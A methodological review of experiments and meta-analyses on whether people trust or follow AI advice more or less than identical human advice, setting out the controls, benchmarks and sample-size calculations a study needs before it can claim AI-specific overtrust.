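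Labels saying who wrote a text seem to affect how people rate it more than how much it persuades them. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), participants rated their trust in online comments at 3.69 with a human label and 2.93 with an AI label. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a news article about universal basic income to a representative sample of 3,861 British adults. A label saying that ChatGPT had generated the article lowered its accuracy ratings by 0.16 points on a five-point scale but had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

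### What belongs to the text and what to the label

The table shows how much an AI label changed the influence of identical messages or of the same chatbot, in points on a 100-point scale. Negative numbers mean the label made them less persuasive.

| Experiment | AI label compared with | Estimated difference | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | No label | 0.1 | −2.0 to 2.1 (90%) |
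| Gallegos and colleagues | No label | 0.1 | −1.7 to 2.0 (95%) |
| Gallegos and colleagues | Human policy expert | −1.0 | −2.9 to 0.8 (95%) |
| Ballot and colleagues | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | −5.9 | −9.2 to −2.6 (95%) |

No experiment here found that an AI label made the same arguments more persuasive, and the intervals allow at most a small effect. Changing the messages had larger effects. Limiting Hackenburg and colleagues' AI to short, slow replies made it 4.2 points less persuasive, and with its usual replies it was 8.2 points more persuasive than ordinary people. The topics and participants differ, so these figures aren't strictly comparable. But they suggest that chatbots persuade people in conversation mainly because they write more, and often better, than the people they are compared with. A person who could produce the same messages at the same speed would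 probably be at least as persuasive.

What people know about an AI can still reduce its influence. A human label seems to have increased persuasion in Ballot and colleagues' experiment, and people resisted more when they learned that a chatbot was biased or had instructions to persuade them.

Most of these label experiments used text written by an AI, so they can't show how people would treat a human's messages under an AI label. Leib and colleagues' experiment on cheating varied both the text and what people knew about its author, but it used short written advice. The closest equivalent in live conversation is *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, in which participants talked to a person or an AI, either of which could be labeled as human or AI. It measured how close people felt to their partner, not whether they took advice.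 Participants felt closer to the AI than to real people, but only when they believed the AI was human. If advice works the same way, messages labeled as AI would have been even more persuasive if people had thought a person wrote them, and studies that compare openly labeled chatbots with people understate how persuasive the chatbots' writing is.

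## Where the experiments agree and why they differ

The experiments seem to contradict each other. Logg and colleagues' participants gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from people, Yang and colleagues' bank customers preferred a banker, and source labels made no clear difference to Gaube and colleagues' physicians. Several meta-analyses have pooled hundreds of comparisons between AI and humans and found a small overall preference for humans, but individual results vary so widely that the average is little help in predicting the result of any one experiment.

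### What the pooled comparisons found

To combine different measures, these meta-analyses use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary). A positive d means that people responded more favourably to AI. If the weight of advice (WOA) has a standard deviation of 0.3, a d of 0.27 means people gave the AI's advice about 0.08 more weight, and a d of −0.50 means they gave it 0.15 less.

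In *AI aversion or appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People favoured AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for treatment tailored to the individual (d = 0.27, 95% interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise they favoured humans (d = −0.50, 95% interval −0.63 to −0.37). MIT Sloan's account of the research gives dating a painting as an example of a task for which people favour AI. This was also one of the tasks in which Vodrahalli and colleagues' participants used advice more often when it was labelled as coming from AI.

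*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 effects from 76,142 people and found an average d of −0.21. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen person responding to an AI is more favourable than one responding to a human, if responses follow a bell curve. A figure of 50% means no preference.

| Pooled comparison | d | Chance that the AI gets the better response |
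|---|---|---|
| Qin: AI seen as more capable, no personal treatment needed | 0.27 | 58% |
| Qin: all other situations | −0.50 | 36% |
| Zehnle: all effects | −0.21 | 44% |
| Zehnle: studies from 2015 to 2019 | −0.42 | 38% |
| Zehnle: studies from 2020 onward | −0.12 | 47% |

Zehnle and colleagues' results imply that the true effect in a new study could lie between −1.20 and 0.78. If true effects follow a bell curve, about a third of them favour AI. One team can therefore find algorithm appreciation and another can find algorithm aversion without either making a mistake.

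The preference for humans seems to be shrinking. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 effects and also found a "small, decreasing reluctance" to accept AI. The meta-analyses probably share many studies, so they don't confirm each other independently. The trend could also reflect changes in the tasks researchers chose and the people they compared AI with. The newest studies in Zehnle and colleagues' meta-analysis date from 2023, so they can't show how people respond after years of using chatbots.

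### Few effects measured reliance on the same advice

Only 67 of Zehnle and colleagues' 440 effects (15%) concerned actual behaviour. Most of the others concerned feelings, judgements or intentions. Only 52 of the 440 (12%) came from studies that gave participants a real incentive. Qin and colleagues' 83 articles cover subjects including automated job interviews, machine-written news and robots in restaurants. Judging by their titles, only about 25 concern advice, recommendations or decision aids.

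Nobody has counted how many of the pooled studies kept the message the same. Neither team analysed this, so neither can give a separate average for identical messages. The averages also don't show whether people relied on either source more than its accuracy warranted. The sign of an average, such as the negative d of −0.21, is therefore weak evidence for or against AI-specific overtrust.

Zehnle and colleagues report that effects shrink as studies become more realistic. The average effect, where negative values mean a preference for humans, was −0.14 for actual behaviour and −0.23 for other measures. It was −0.16 with incentives and −0.22 without. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, and the preference for humans was slightly larger in field studies (−0.25) than in other studies (−0.21).

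### Who the human advisor is

The choice of human comparator makes a clearer difference. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.27 when the human was an expert and 0.01 otherwise. Experts were the comparator for 81% of the effects, which helps explain why the overall average favours humans.

Hou and Jung (2021), in *Who is the Expert?*, noticed the same pattern in earlier experiments. Studies that found algorithm aversion tended to compare the algorithm with a physician, a financial expert or "a very well qualified person", while those that found appreciation tended to compare it with other participants. Hou and Jung then tried to produce both results by changing only the descriptions of the advisors.

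Their participants, recruited through the online work platform Mechanical Turk, answered questions such as how many shapes in a picture were green triangles. They then saw a suggestion that was always 6 to 9 points above or below their first answer, on a scale from 0 to 100. This kept the distance between answer and advice nearly constant, which Fu and Hanaki's comparison of ChatGPT with students could not do. In the first two experiments, each participant received advice from a human and a machine. In the third, the human and the machine were chosen at random from six descriptions.

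| Experiment | Human advisor | WOA | Machine advisor | WOA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Online worker who outscored most participants | 0.45 | AI that outscored most participants | 0.57 |
| 2 | Group of experts with years of experience | 0.58 | Algorithm combining online workers' answers | 0.45 |
| 3 | Online worker who outscored most participants | 0.41 | AI that outscored most participants | 0.61 |
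| 3 | Group of experts with years of experience | 0.69 | Algorithm combining online workers' answers | 0.51 |
| 3 | Person picked at random | 0.44 | Computer picked at random | 0.56 |

The new descriptions reversed the preference between Experiments 1 and 2. In Experiment 3, WOA ranged from 0.41 to 0.69 across the three human advisors, but only from 0.51 to 0.61 across the machines. A researcher would have reported algorithm appreciation after comparing the AI with the online worker, aversion after comparing the combined algorithm with the experts, and no significant difference after comparing the AI with the experts.

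These comparisons are imprecise. After Hou and Jung corrected for multiple comparisons, the only significant differences in Experiment 3 were between the experts and the other two humans. They also kept only 47 of 120 participants in Experiment 1, 36 of 120 in Experiment 2 and 129 of 408 in Experiment 3, mostly because the others failed attention checks or moved the slider erratically. Every participant saw both kinds of advisor, so these exclusions removed the same people from both sides of the comparison, but the results still describe an unusually careful minority of participants.

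In Hou and Jung's Experiment 1, the AI and the online worker had the same record, yet the AI had more influence. They don't take this as proof of an underlying preference for AI, because the two labels suggest different levels of skill even without a description. Horowitz and Kahn gave an algorithm and a military analyst the same training and found no consistent advantage for the algorithm.

Participants also rated each advisor's expertise, and in the first two experiments these ratings statistically accounted for the whole difference in influence. But participants gave the ratings after using the advice, so some may have rated an advisor as more expert because they had just followed it.

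### What kind of task it is

Evidence is mixed on whether people prefer algorithms for objective tasks and humans for subjective ones, as many researchers expect. Hou and Jung report that Castelo and colleagues found less algorithm aversion in more objective tasks, but Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation even for predictions of romantic attraction. Hou and Jung's own comparison of analytical and creative questions showed no clear effect. Zehnle and colleagues' averages were −0.19 for objective tasks and −0.26 for subjective ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

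Whether people think AI is good at the task seems to matter more. In a supplementary analysis, Qin and colleagues sorted tasks by how capable AI seemed and how emotional they were. Where AI seemed more capable, the average d was 0.07 for unemotional tasks and 0.18 for emotional ones. Where it seemed less capable, the averages were −0.53 and −0.50. The perceived need for individual treatment also mattered. In another analysis, limited to tasks where AI seemed capable, d was 0.20 when that need was low and −0.36 when it was high.

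Qin and colleagues had outside coders, not the original participants, rate how capable AI seemed in each task, so their analysis can't show whether the people who preferred AI were the ones who thought it capable. Vodrahalli and colleagues partly fill this gap. They found that participants' own beliefs about which source was better predicted whether they used its advice.

Even under the conditions that favour AI, results differ between studies. After removing outliers, Qin and colleagues estimated that 80% of true effects in tasks that meet these conditions would fall between −0.14 and 0.67, so some would still favour humans.

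### Judging advice, choosing an advisor and following advice

Another meta-analysis, summarised in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, separates people who only judge advice from people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who only judged it showed no significant preference between AI and human content. Those who had to decide preferred human advice, although less so when the decision had little personal relevance. The association calls the preference for human advice strong but gives no figure for it.

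In several experiments, people rated the AI or its content lower, but it did not clearly influence them less. This was true of radiologists in Gaube and colleagues' study, participants in Landes and colleagues' study, and news readers in Wang and colleagues' study.

The other meta-analyses don't resolve this. Qin and colleagues found that appreciation was stronger in attitudes than in behaviour, which fits the association's summary, but Zehnle and colleagues found no clear difference between actual behaviour and other measures.

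Part of the conflict may come from treating choosing an advisor and revising an estimate as the same behaviour. Someone who chooses between a human and an AI financial advisor before seeing any advice can rely only on their opinion of each source. Someone revising an estimate has also read the advice, which may convince them whichever source it is attributed to. Hou and Jung point out that many experiments ask people to choose a source and don't measure how much its advice influences them. A preference for human advisors could therefore be strong in choices and weak or absent in revisions. None of the meta-analyses reports separate results for choices and revisions, so this is only a possible explanation.

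Seeing both sources may also make people judge AI more harshly. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.38 when the same people responded to both sources and −0.19 when separate groups responded to each. Qin and colleagues also found more appreciation of AI with separate groups.

### After the advisor makes a mistake

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) named the phenomenon and reported five studies with about 2,400 people. In three studies, participants used application data to predict how successful business students had been. In the other two, they ranked US states by number of airline passengers. A statistical model did the same tasks and was more accurate on average than the participants in every study.

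In the four main studies, the researchers randomly assigned people to see past forecasts, along with the correct answers, from the model, a human, both or neither. Participants then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than those who had not. Participants who had seen both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though most of them had seen it do better.

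In most of these studies, participants chose between the model's forecasts and their own, so they may have rejected the model because they trusted themselves. In Study 4, 354 people chose between the model and another person instead. The model's forecasts missed by an average of 23 percentiles and the other person's by 27. People who had seen the model perform were again less likely to choose it than people who had not, even when they had seen it beat the other person.

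Study 4 also shows that people hold mistakes against humans. On a five-point scale, seeing the model's forecasts lowered confidence in the model by about 0.43 points, and seeing the person's forecasts lowered confidence in the person by about 0.18. Dietvorst and colleagues don't report a direct test of the difference, but their averages and test results imply that it is about 0.25 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.02 to 0.47. The study is therefore fairly weak evidence that people respond more harshly to the model, although the person's mistakes were larger.

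People may also have lost more confidence in the model because they expected more of it. In the larger airline study, participants who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. The model actually got 6 right and participants got 2, so they overestimated the model by 24 states and themselves by 15.

In Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 4, people who had not seen either forecaster perform were more confident in the model than in the other person (3.30 against 3.11), while those who had seen both were about equally confident in the two. People may therefore favour an algorithm at first and lose that preference once they see its mistakes. This makes the results easier to reconcile with those of Logg and colleagues, whose participants received no feedback on the algorithm's mistakes.

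Other evidence is mixed. According to *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024), Prahl and Van Swol also found in 2017 that people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it err. Bogert and colleagues found that people penalized an algorithm only slightly more than a crowd for wrong advice. Logg and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Dijkstra in which people still preferred a computer's advice after seeing it make mistakes.

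With continued use, people can even come to adopt an algorithm's advice more often than a human's. In *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors* (2021), participants initially adopted advice from a human and an unexplained algorithm about equally often (56% and 57.7%). By the seventh day, the adoption rate was 16.3 percentage points higher for the algorithm. Whether people turn against an algorithm probably depends on how well it performs compared with what they expected.

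### Does AI change how people take advice?

The best evidence for a distinct response to AI comes from cases where people treat AI and human advisors differently even though the AI performs at least as well. Zehnle and colleagues found an average d of −0.23 in the 102 effects where the AI performed as well as the human. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants avoided a model that had outperformed the human it was compared with. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, an AI's recommendation to invest had no significant effect on expert investors' evaluations. The experts believed that recommending an investment required tacit knowledge (judgement gained from experience) and that AI could not use such knowledge well. Their response to human advice did not depend in this way on what was recommended.

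All of this evidence suggests that people rely less on AI, the opposite of AI-specific overtrust. An older result points the other way. In a 1998 study by Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, as described by Logg and colleagues, participants who saw identical arguments about logic problems were more likely to agree when the source was called an "expert system" than when it was called a "human". But only the machine's label included the word "expert".

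Some evidence suggests that deference to AI is general advice-taking, in which people weigh advice by how good they expect it to be, whoever gives it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 346 effects from 17,296 people. Of the characteristics it tested, only information about the advisor's likely quality independently predicted WOA. In Hou and Jung's experiments, WOA was 0.28 higher for experts than for an online worker, a larger gap than any between matched human and machine advisors. Once Vodrahalli and colleagues accounted for beliefs about which source was better, labeling advice as human or AI made no clear difference. Gallegos and colleagues found that the same arguments were about equally persuasive whether attributed to a human policy expert or an AI one.

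The two accounts differ over what preference remains once people believe that an AI and a human are equally good. *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025) separates aversion based on beliefs about ability from a dislike of choosing algorithms as such. In a preregistered experiment, people evaluated answers to economic questions with varying information about whether a human or an algorithm had written them. They did not systematically favour the human answers, which is evidence against a general dislike of algorithms, though people may rate an answer highly without relying on it.

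Beliefs could also explain why people penalise machines more for mistakes. People may see a person's error as a lapse but a machine's as a fault that will recur, so the machine's error lowers their confidence in its next answer more. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants thought that people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. In five incentivised studies with 1,167 people, *Preventing algorithm aversion* found that labelling an algorithm as able to learn made people use it more.

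Beliefs about the model's performance may not fully explain people's choices, however. In the larger airline study, some participants thought the model would make perfect predictions more often than they would. Of these, 63% chose the model if they hadn't seen it perform, compared with 55% if they had. The alternative was their own forecast, so the remaining reluctance could be attachment to their own judgement rather than a response to AI in particular.

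How people take advice in general therefore explains more of the variation between experiments, including why changing the human advisor that AI is compared with can reverse the result. But this doesn't mean people rely on AI sensibly. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, reviewed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that people may underuse good systems and over-rely on poor ones. Someone who weighs every advisor by its expected quality will make both mistakes when those expectations are wrong.

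## Controls a study needs before it can claim overtrust in AI

A study has to rule out other reasons people follow wrong advice before it can claim overtrust in AI. The reasons it has to rule out depend on the claim.

| Claim | Controls |
|---|---|
| AI advice misleads people | A group without advice; advice that everyone sees; both right and wrong advice |
| People over-rely on AI | A benchmark based on the AI's accuracy, people's own accuracy and what they knew about the AI |
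| People overtrust AI in particular | A human source with the same words, expressed confidence, stated accuracy and expertise; belief checks without exclusions; several messages; pay for accuracy; a direct test of the difference between sources |

AI-specific overtrust is a kind of overreliance, so a study that claims it needs the benchmark as well as the human source.

### Showing that AI advice misleads people

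A group that answers without advice shows how often people would have been wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave included one, but Gaube and colleagues did not.

Recording a first answer helps but doesn't fully replace a no-advice control group, because people sometimes change their minds on their own. Jones and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that someone whose confidence in their first answer is c, on a scale from 0 to 1, would switch by chance (1 − c) ÷ 2 of the time. That is 50% for someone with no confidence and 2.5% for someone who is 95% sure. The formula is plausible, but researchers could measure the rate directly by having a group answer each question twice with no advice in between.

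Everyone in the advice group should see the advice, because people who choose to ask for it may differ from those who don't. If a study leaves that choice to participants, as Shaw and Nave's did, it should compare everyone who had access to the chatbot, including those who never opened it, with everyone who had no access.

A study should include both right and wrong advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* describes four possible outcomes when an AI contradicts a person's first answer. Someone who was right can keep that answer or switch to the AI's wrong one. Someone who was wrong can switch to the AI's right answer or keep the wrong one. If all the advice is wrong, the last two outcomes can't occur, so the experiment can't show whether people who follow bad advice also benefit from good advice.

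*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on used-car prices, shows why a study needs to include both right and wrong advice. Its 240 participants received advice from an AI that assessed each car from its photographs and its specifications. Some also saw the two separate assessments. When these agreed, seeing them made people follow the AI more, whether its advice was right or wrong. Agreement did not make the advice more reliable, because the researchers had chosen cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. The display would have seemed purely harmful if the study had included only wrong advice, and purely helpful if it had included only right advice.

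The advisor's actual accuracy should also match the accuracy participants are told to expect. If they read that an AI is 80% accurate but half its advice is wrong, they may follow the wrong advice only because they believed the researchers.

### Showing that people rely on AI too much

Following an advisor that is sometimes wrong can be the best policy. Suppose a person gets 60 of 100 two-option questions right and an AI gets 75 right. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 45 questions on average, and the AI will be right on 30 of those.

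| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 45 | 15 |
| Person wrong | 30 | 10 |

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 45 questions, and the AI is right on 30 of them and the person on the other 15. Over the whole test, the person would get 60 questions right by never following the AI and 75 by always following it. Unless people can tell when the AI is wrong, always following it is the best they can do, even though it means giving up 15 right answers. A study that counted each of those 15 as overreliance would give this policy the worst possible score.

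The same reasoning gives a rule for individual questions. If the AI is right with probability a and the person with probability c, then the AI alone is right with probability a(1 − c) and the person alone with probability c(1 − a). The first probability is larger whenever a is greater than c, so when the two disagree, the person should follow the AI if it is more likely to be right than they are. Someone who is guessing should follow an AI that is right 75% of the time, while someone with good reason to be 90% sure should not.

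The benchmark therefore depends on what people can recognise about each case. *In Search of Verifiability* gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can fail in snow. An experienced photographer who overrides it in snow is using it well. A beginner who leaves it on may be doing the best they can with what they know.

Whether deference to an AI counts as overtrust also depends on what people know about the AI, so a study should report both how accurate the AI was and what participants could tell about its accuracy.

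Data from real experiments show that counting only the AI mistakes people follow can be misleading. *Beyond AI advice* pooled ten datasets, including medical diagnosis and the detection of fake videos. In 21% of cases, the AI disagreed with a person's first answer and was right, and in 13% it disagreed and was wrong. When they disagreed, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. A count of followed mistakes would therefore show overreliance in about one in five of the cases where the AI wrongly disagreed. But by these figures, people relied on the AI too little on average, since they ended up with the right answer in about 52% of disagreements and would have been right in about 62% had they always followed it.

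Guo and colleagues found something similar when they reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at the task than the participants that they would have scored higher in every version of the experiment by always following it.

Few studies give participants enough information to work out the best decision. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. Of these, 39 concluded that people's decisions were flawed, but only 10 of the 39 gave at least one group of participants the information a perfectly rational person would have needed.

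They illustrate the problem with an imaginary study in which people decide whether to book flights. Participants read that an AI predicts delays with 80% accuracy, and they see a confidence figure for each prediction. They lose 50 cents whenever they book a delayed flight or turn down a punctual one. The researchers find that explaining the AI's predictions makes people follow more of its mistakes, and conclude that explanations cause overreliance. But the researchers never tell participants how often flights are delayed, and they describe the confidence figure ambiguously.

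The right decision can depend on the missing delay rate. Suppose the AI flags 80% of delayed flights and wrongly flags 20% of punctual ones. If half of 100 flights are delayed, it flags 40 delayed flights and 10 punctual ones, so a warning is right 80% of the time. If only 10 are delayed, it flags 8 delayed flights and 18 punctual ones, so a warning is right only 31% of the time. People should follow the warning in the first case and ignore it in the second, although the AI is 80% accurate in both.

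Hullman and colleagues also recommend telling participants how researchers will score their decisions and paying them by the same rule. Otherwise, a participant trying to avoid one kind of error may look biased to a researcher who cares more about another. If participants learn the right answer after each question, the benchmark should change as they learn, because following an unfamiliar advisor's first mistake may be reasonable even if following its tenth is not.

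### Showing that people overtrust AI in particular

A study of overtrust specific to AI needs to compare the AI with an equally qualified human source that gives the same advice. The wording, hedging, stated confidence and timing should be the same, and so should the description of each source's credentials. For example, one group could read that the advice comes from "an AI system trained in physics, which was right on 75 of 100 similar questions", and the other that it comes from "a person trained in physics" with the same record. Gallegos and colleagues' two labels came close to this, but Krügel and colleagues' did not.

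Participants may expect different accuracy from an AI and a person even when the two are described identically. Jones and colleagues suggest that participants may treat 75 right answers as stronger evidence about an AI's next answer than about a person's. Before showing any advice, researchers can ask participants how likely each source is to be right. If participants expect the AI to be right more often, that may explain why they rely on it more, but the extra reliance is still an effect of the label. Whether participants are right to rely on it more depends on whether that expectation is reasonable.

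**Belief checks.** Researchers should ask participants who they thought had advised them, but shouldn't exclude anyone based on the answer. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, warn against selecting participants by anything the treatment could have changed. Krügel and colleagues' exclusions had this problem.

*How Dropping Subjects Who Failed Manipulation Checks Can Bias Your Results* describes an experiment in which participants read a fictional news story about either economic growth or decline, then said which it had described. Their answers partly reflected what they already believed about the economy, so excluding those who answered wrongly left two groups with different prior beliefs. A difference between the groups could then appear even if the story had no effect. Ballot and colleagues' exclusions carry the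 same risk.

Checks that participants complete before they see a label don't cause this problem. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, 11 of the 15 exclusions were for wrong answers to attention questions or very fast responses in the opening survey, before participants saw any advisor. The other four admitted at the end that they had consulted outside sources.

It also matters when a study asks participants whether they thought their partner was human. Hackenburg and colleagues never asked, because most participants had several conversations and the question might have affected the later ones. Asking only after the last decision would avoid this problem.

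A study needs to test several messages, because a label might matter more for one argument than for another. Suppose the label's effect varies between messages with a standard deviation of 6 percentage points. A study of one message would then estimate the average effect across all such messages with a margin of error of about 12 points, however many people took part. Ten messages would reduce this to about 4 points, and 60 to about 1.5. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used 60 policy issues, whereas Krügel and colleagues' follow-up used one text for pushing the stranger and one against.

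Results can vary widely between questions. In their first three experiments, Jones and colleagues asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day 10 size. The right answer is day 9. When the AI had to argue for day 5, it abandoned that position in 54% of conversations, and this question accounted for almost half of all the times an AI gave in. The researchers dropped it from Experiment 4.

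**Payment for accuracy.** People with nothing at stake may accept whatever they read to avoid the effort of checking it, which would look like trust. Jones and colleagues paid Experiment 4 participants a flat $11, and Gaube and colleagues' physicians faced no consequences for mistakes. Researchers should pay for correct final answers under both labels, and vary feedback separately. Shaw and Nave gave the same group both bonuses and feedback, so we can't tell which one reduced the rate at which people followed wrong answers.

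A study must compare the group given AI advice directly with the group given human advice, rather than comparing each with a group given no advice. Suppose 40% of people choose the wrong answer alone, 48% after AI advice and 46% after human advice, with 400 people in each group. The 8-point effect of AI advice is statistically significant, but the 6-point effect of human advice is not. A careless report might conclude that only the AI misled people, even though the two effects differ by just 2 points.

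### An invented study with 400 people in each group

Suppose a study divides 1,200 people into three groups of 400 and asks everyone the same question, which has two possible answers. One group gets no advice. The other two read the same argument for the wrong answer, but one group is told it came from an AI and the other that it came from a person. The two advisors are otherwise described in the same way, and participants earn a bonus for a correct answer. Without advice, 40% of people choose the wrong answer, compared with 62% of those given AI advice and 60% of those given human advice.

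The standard error of the difference between the two sources is

√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400 + 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 400) = 0.034

or 3.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 6.8 points, on either side of the estimate.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI advice and no advice | 22 points | 15 to 29 |
| Human advice and no advice | 20 points | 13 to 27 |
| AI advice and human advice | 2 points | −5 to 9 |

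The AI's advice clearly misled people, lowering the number of correct answers per 100 people from the 60 they would have given alone to about 38. But this doesn't show that they relied on the AI too much. If they had read that it was right on 75% of similar questions, following it could have been sensible. To show overreliance, a study would need more questions, including some where the advice was right, and a comparison with the best policy for when to follow it.

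The study doesn't show AI-specific overtrust either. Per 100 people, the AI might mislead anywhere from 5 fewer to 9 more than a person would. The group without advice can't make this estimate more precise, because its 40% cancels out when one effect is subtracted from the other. Researchers who care mainly about the source of the advice would get a more precise estimate by putting more participants in the two groups with advice.

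Participants' doubts about the labels would add more uncertainty. Suppose everyone in the AI group believed their label but only 64% of the human group did, the share that Maier and colleagues found. If the label matters only through what people believe, dividing the difference between the groups by 0.64 estimates the label's effect on those whose belief it changed. The difference becomes about 3 points, with an interval from −7 to 14. Unlike excluding people who doubted their label, this method keeps everyone in the analysis.

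A non-significant difference does not show that people treat the two sources alike, although researchers often misread such results as showing no effect, as Lakens (2017) explains in *Equivalence Tests*. To claim that there is no meaningful difference, researchers must first decide how large a difference would matter, which sets an upper and a lower bound. They then use two one-sided tests, one to reject a difference above the upper bound and one to reject a difference below the lower bound. With the usual 5% threshold, they can claim equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between the bounds.

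The bound should depend on practical consequences. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain, which patients often rate on a 100-millimetre line. Patients say they feel slightly better after a change of about 9 millimetres, so researchers might treat smaller differences as unimportant. In a study of advice, researchers might decide that 5 extra people misled per 100 would matter. They should choose the bound before seeing the data, since otherwise they could pick one that the result happens to meet.

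The invented study fails this test because its 90% interval runs from about −4 to 8 points. With 400 people in each group, it could not have passed whatever the result, because the interval extends about 5.7 points either way and would include a 5-point difference even if the observed difference were zero.

A sample-size calculator from Zarathu gives the formula for a larger study. If the groups are equal in size and the true difference is zero, the number of people needed in each is

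n = 2p(1 − p) × [(1.645 + 1.282) ÷ bound]²

where p is the share who choose the wrong answer. The two numbers in the brackets correspond to a 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of passing the test. With p = 0.6 and a bound of 0.05, the formula gives 1,645 people per group, or roughly 1,650. As a check, it also reproduces an example from UC Davis Health, in which a success rate of 85% and a bound of 10 points require 219 people per group.

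The number of people a study needs depends heavily on the bound. A bound of 10 points would require only about 410 per group. If the true difference were 2 points rather than zero, showing that it was under 5 would take about 3,270 per group, because the estimate would tend to fall closer to the upper bound.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, though answers from the same person are not independent. If each person answers five questions and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.2, about 590 people per group would provide as much information as 1,645 people who answer once.

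A more sensitive measure also helps. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed equivalence with about 500 people per group. Their bound of 3.7 points on an attitude scale was 0.15 standard deviations, whereas a bound of 5 percentage points around a rate of 60% is only about 0.10. They also measured attitudes before the conversation, which lets researchers remove some of the variation between people. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* had a planned sample of 700 people per group, chosen to detect a difference of 0.15 standard deviations. Showing that a difference is smaller than that would take about 760 per group by the same kind of calculation.

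### Does matching remove what makes AI persuasive?

One objection to these controls is that they remove the features that make AI persuasive in practice. Few people can write long, fluent answers in seconds, as a chatbot can, so an experiment that shortens the AI's messages or attributes them to a person tests an advisor that people seldom encounter. Matching the messages would probably have removed much of GPT-5's advantage over the human advisors in Jones and colleagues' study.

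The standard measures may also miss some of a chatbot's influence. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the judge-advisor design requires a clear separation between a person's own answer and the advice. In a long conversation, a chatbot may shape how someone thinks about a problem before they have an answer to change. People may also accept only part of a response, which a switch rate can't measure. Participants are often unrepresentative too. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of their 22 experiments used novices.

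These are good reasons to study natural conversations, which can test whether people who consult a chatbot make more mistakes than people who consult someone else. A matched experiment instead tests whether people would follow the same words less if they thought a person had written them. Chatbot users could make more mistakes even if the supposed author made no difference, because the chatbot may simply argue better.

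If people trust a message more because an AI wrote it, telling them about the AI's record may reduce overtrust. If long messages full of claims persuade people no matter who writes them, people need help checking the claims, which would also protect them from skilled human persuaders.

In natural comparisons, the human advisors should be people whom participants would otherwise consult, such as a doctor or a colleague, and they should believe what they say. In Jones and colleagues' Experiment 4, human advisors arguing for a wrong answer on the last question succeeded 43% of the time if they had originally chosen that answer themselves, and 26% if they had not. The groups were small, but the gap suggests that people who argue for a falsehood on instruction may be less persuasive than people who are sincerely mistaken. An experiment that relies on instructed advisors could therefore make AI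 look unusually persuasive.

Human advisors must also write their own messages. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting so that their persuaders couldn't send text from a chatbot.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measures for longer conversations, such as how much a person's draft changes, whether they open the cited sources, and whether the advice helped them days or weeks later. To compare AI with human advisors, researchers would have to apply the same measures to people who consult a human.

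A single study can answer both questions if it uses natural messages from AI and people and shows each kind under both an AI label and a human label. Festor and colleagues used both labels for written advice, but false labels are harder to maintain in live conversation, where people may recognise an AI's style.

### How the main experiments score

Vodrahalli and colleagues' experiments include more of these controls than any others in the table below. Where the AI label increased reliance, participants' accuracy also improved more, so the extra reliance was not overtrust. The most common problems in the other experiments are unequal descriptions of the two sources and too little information about accuracy.

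| Study | Unaided baseline | Right and wrong advice | Participants knew or could learn accuracy | Human source with same words | Equal credentials | Main remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave | Yes | Yes | Only with feedback in Study 3 | No | No human source | No human advisor |
| Logg and colleagues, weight task | Yes | Right only | No | Yes | No | Extra reliance could only help |
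| Bogert and colleagues, third experiment | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | People may have expected the algorithm to be better |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, 80% | Yes | Yes | People may have doubted the stated accuracy |
| Horowitz and Kahn | Yes | Yes | Training described, no figure | Yes | Yes | One key analysis includes rounds without advice |
| Gaube and colleagues, first experiment | No | Yes | "On par with experts", no figure | Yes | Yes | Only two wrong diagnoses per physician |
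| Alon-Barkat and Busuioc | No | No correct answer | Yes, 95% for the scores | Yes | Yes | Few people followed either source |
| Krügel and colleagues, follow-up | No | No correct answer | Not applicable | Yes | No | No direct test; exclusions after the advice |
| Jones and colleagues, Experiment 4 | Yes | Yes | Learned from feedback | No, people wrote their own | Same description and record | Messages differed in length and quality |
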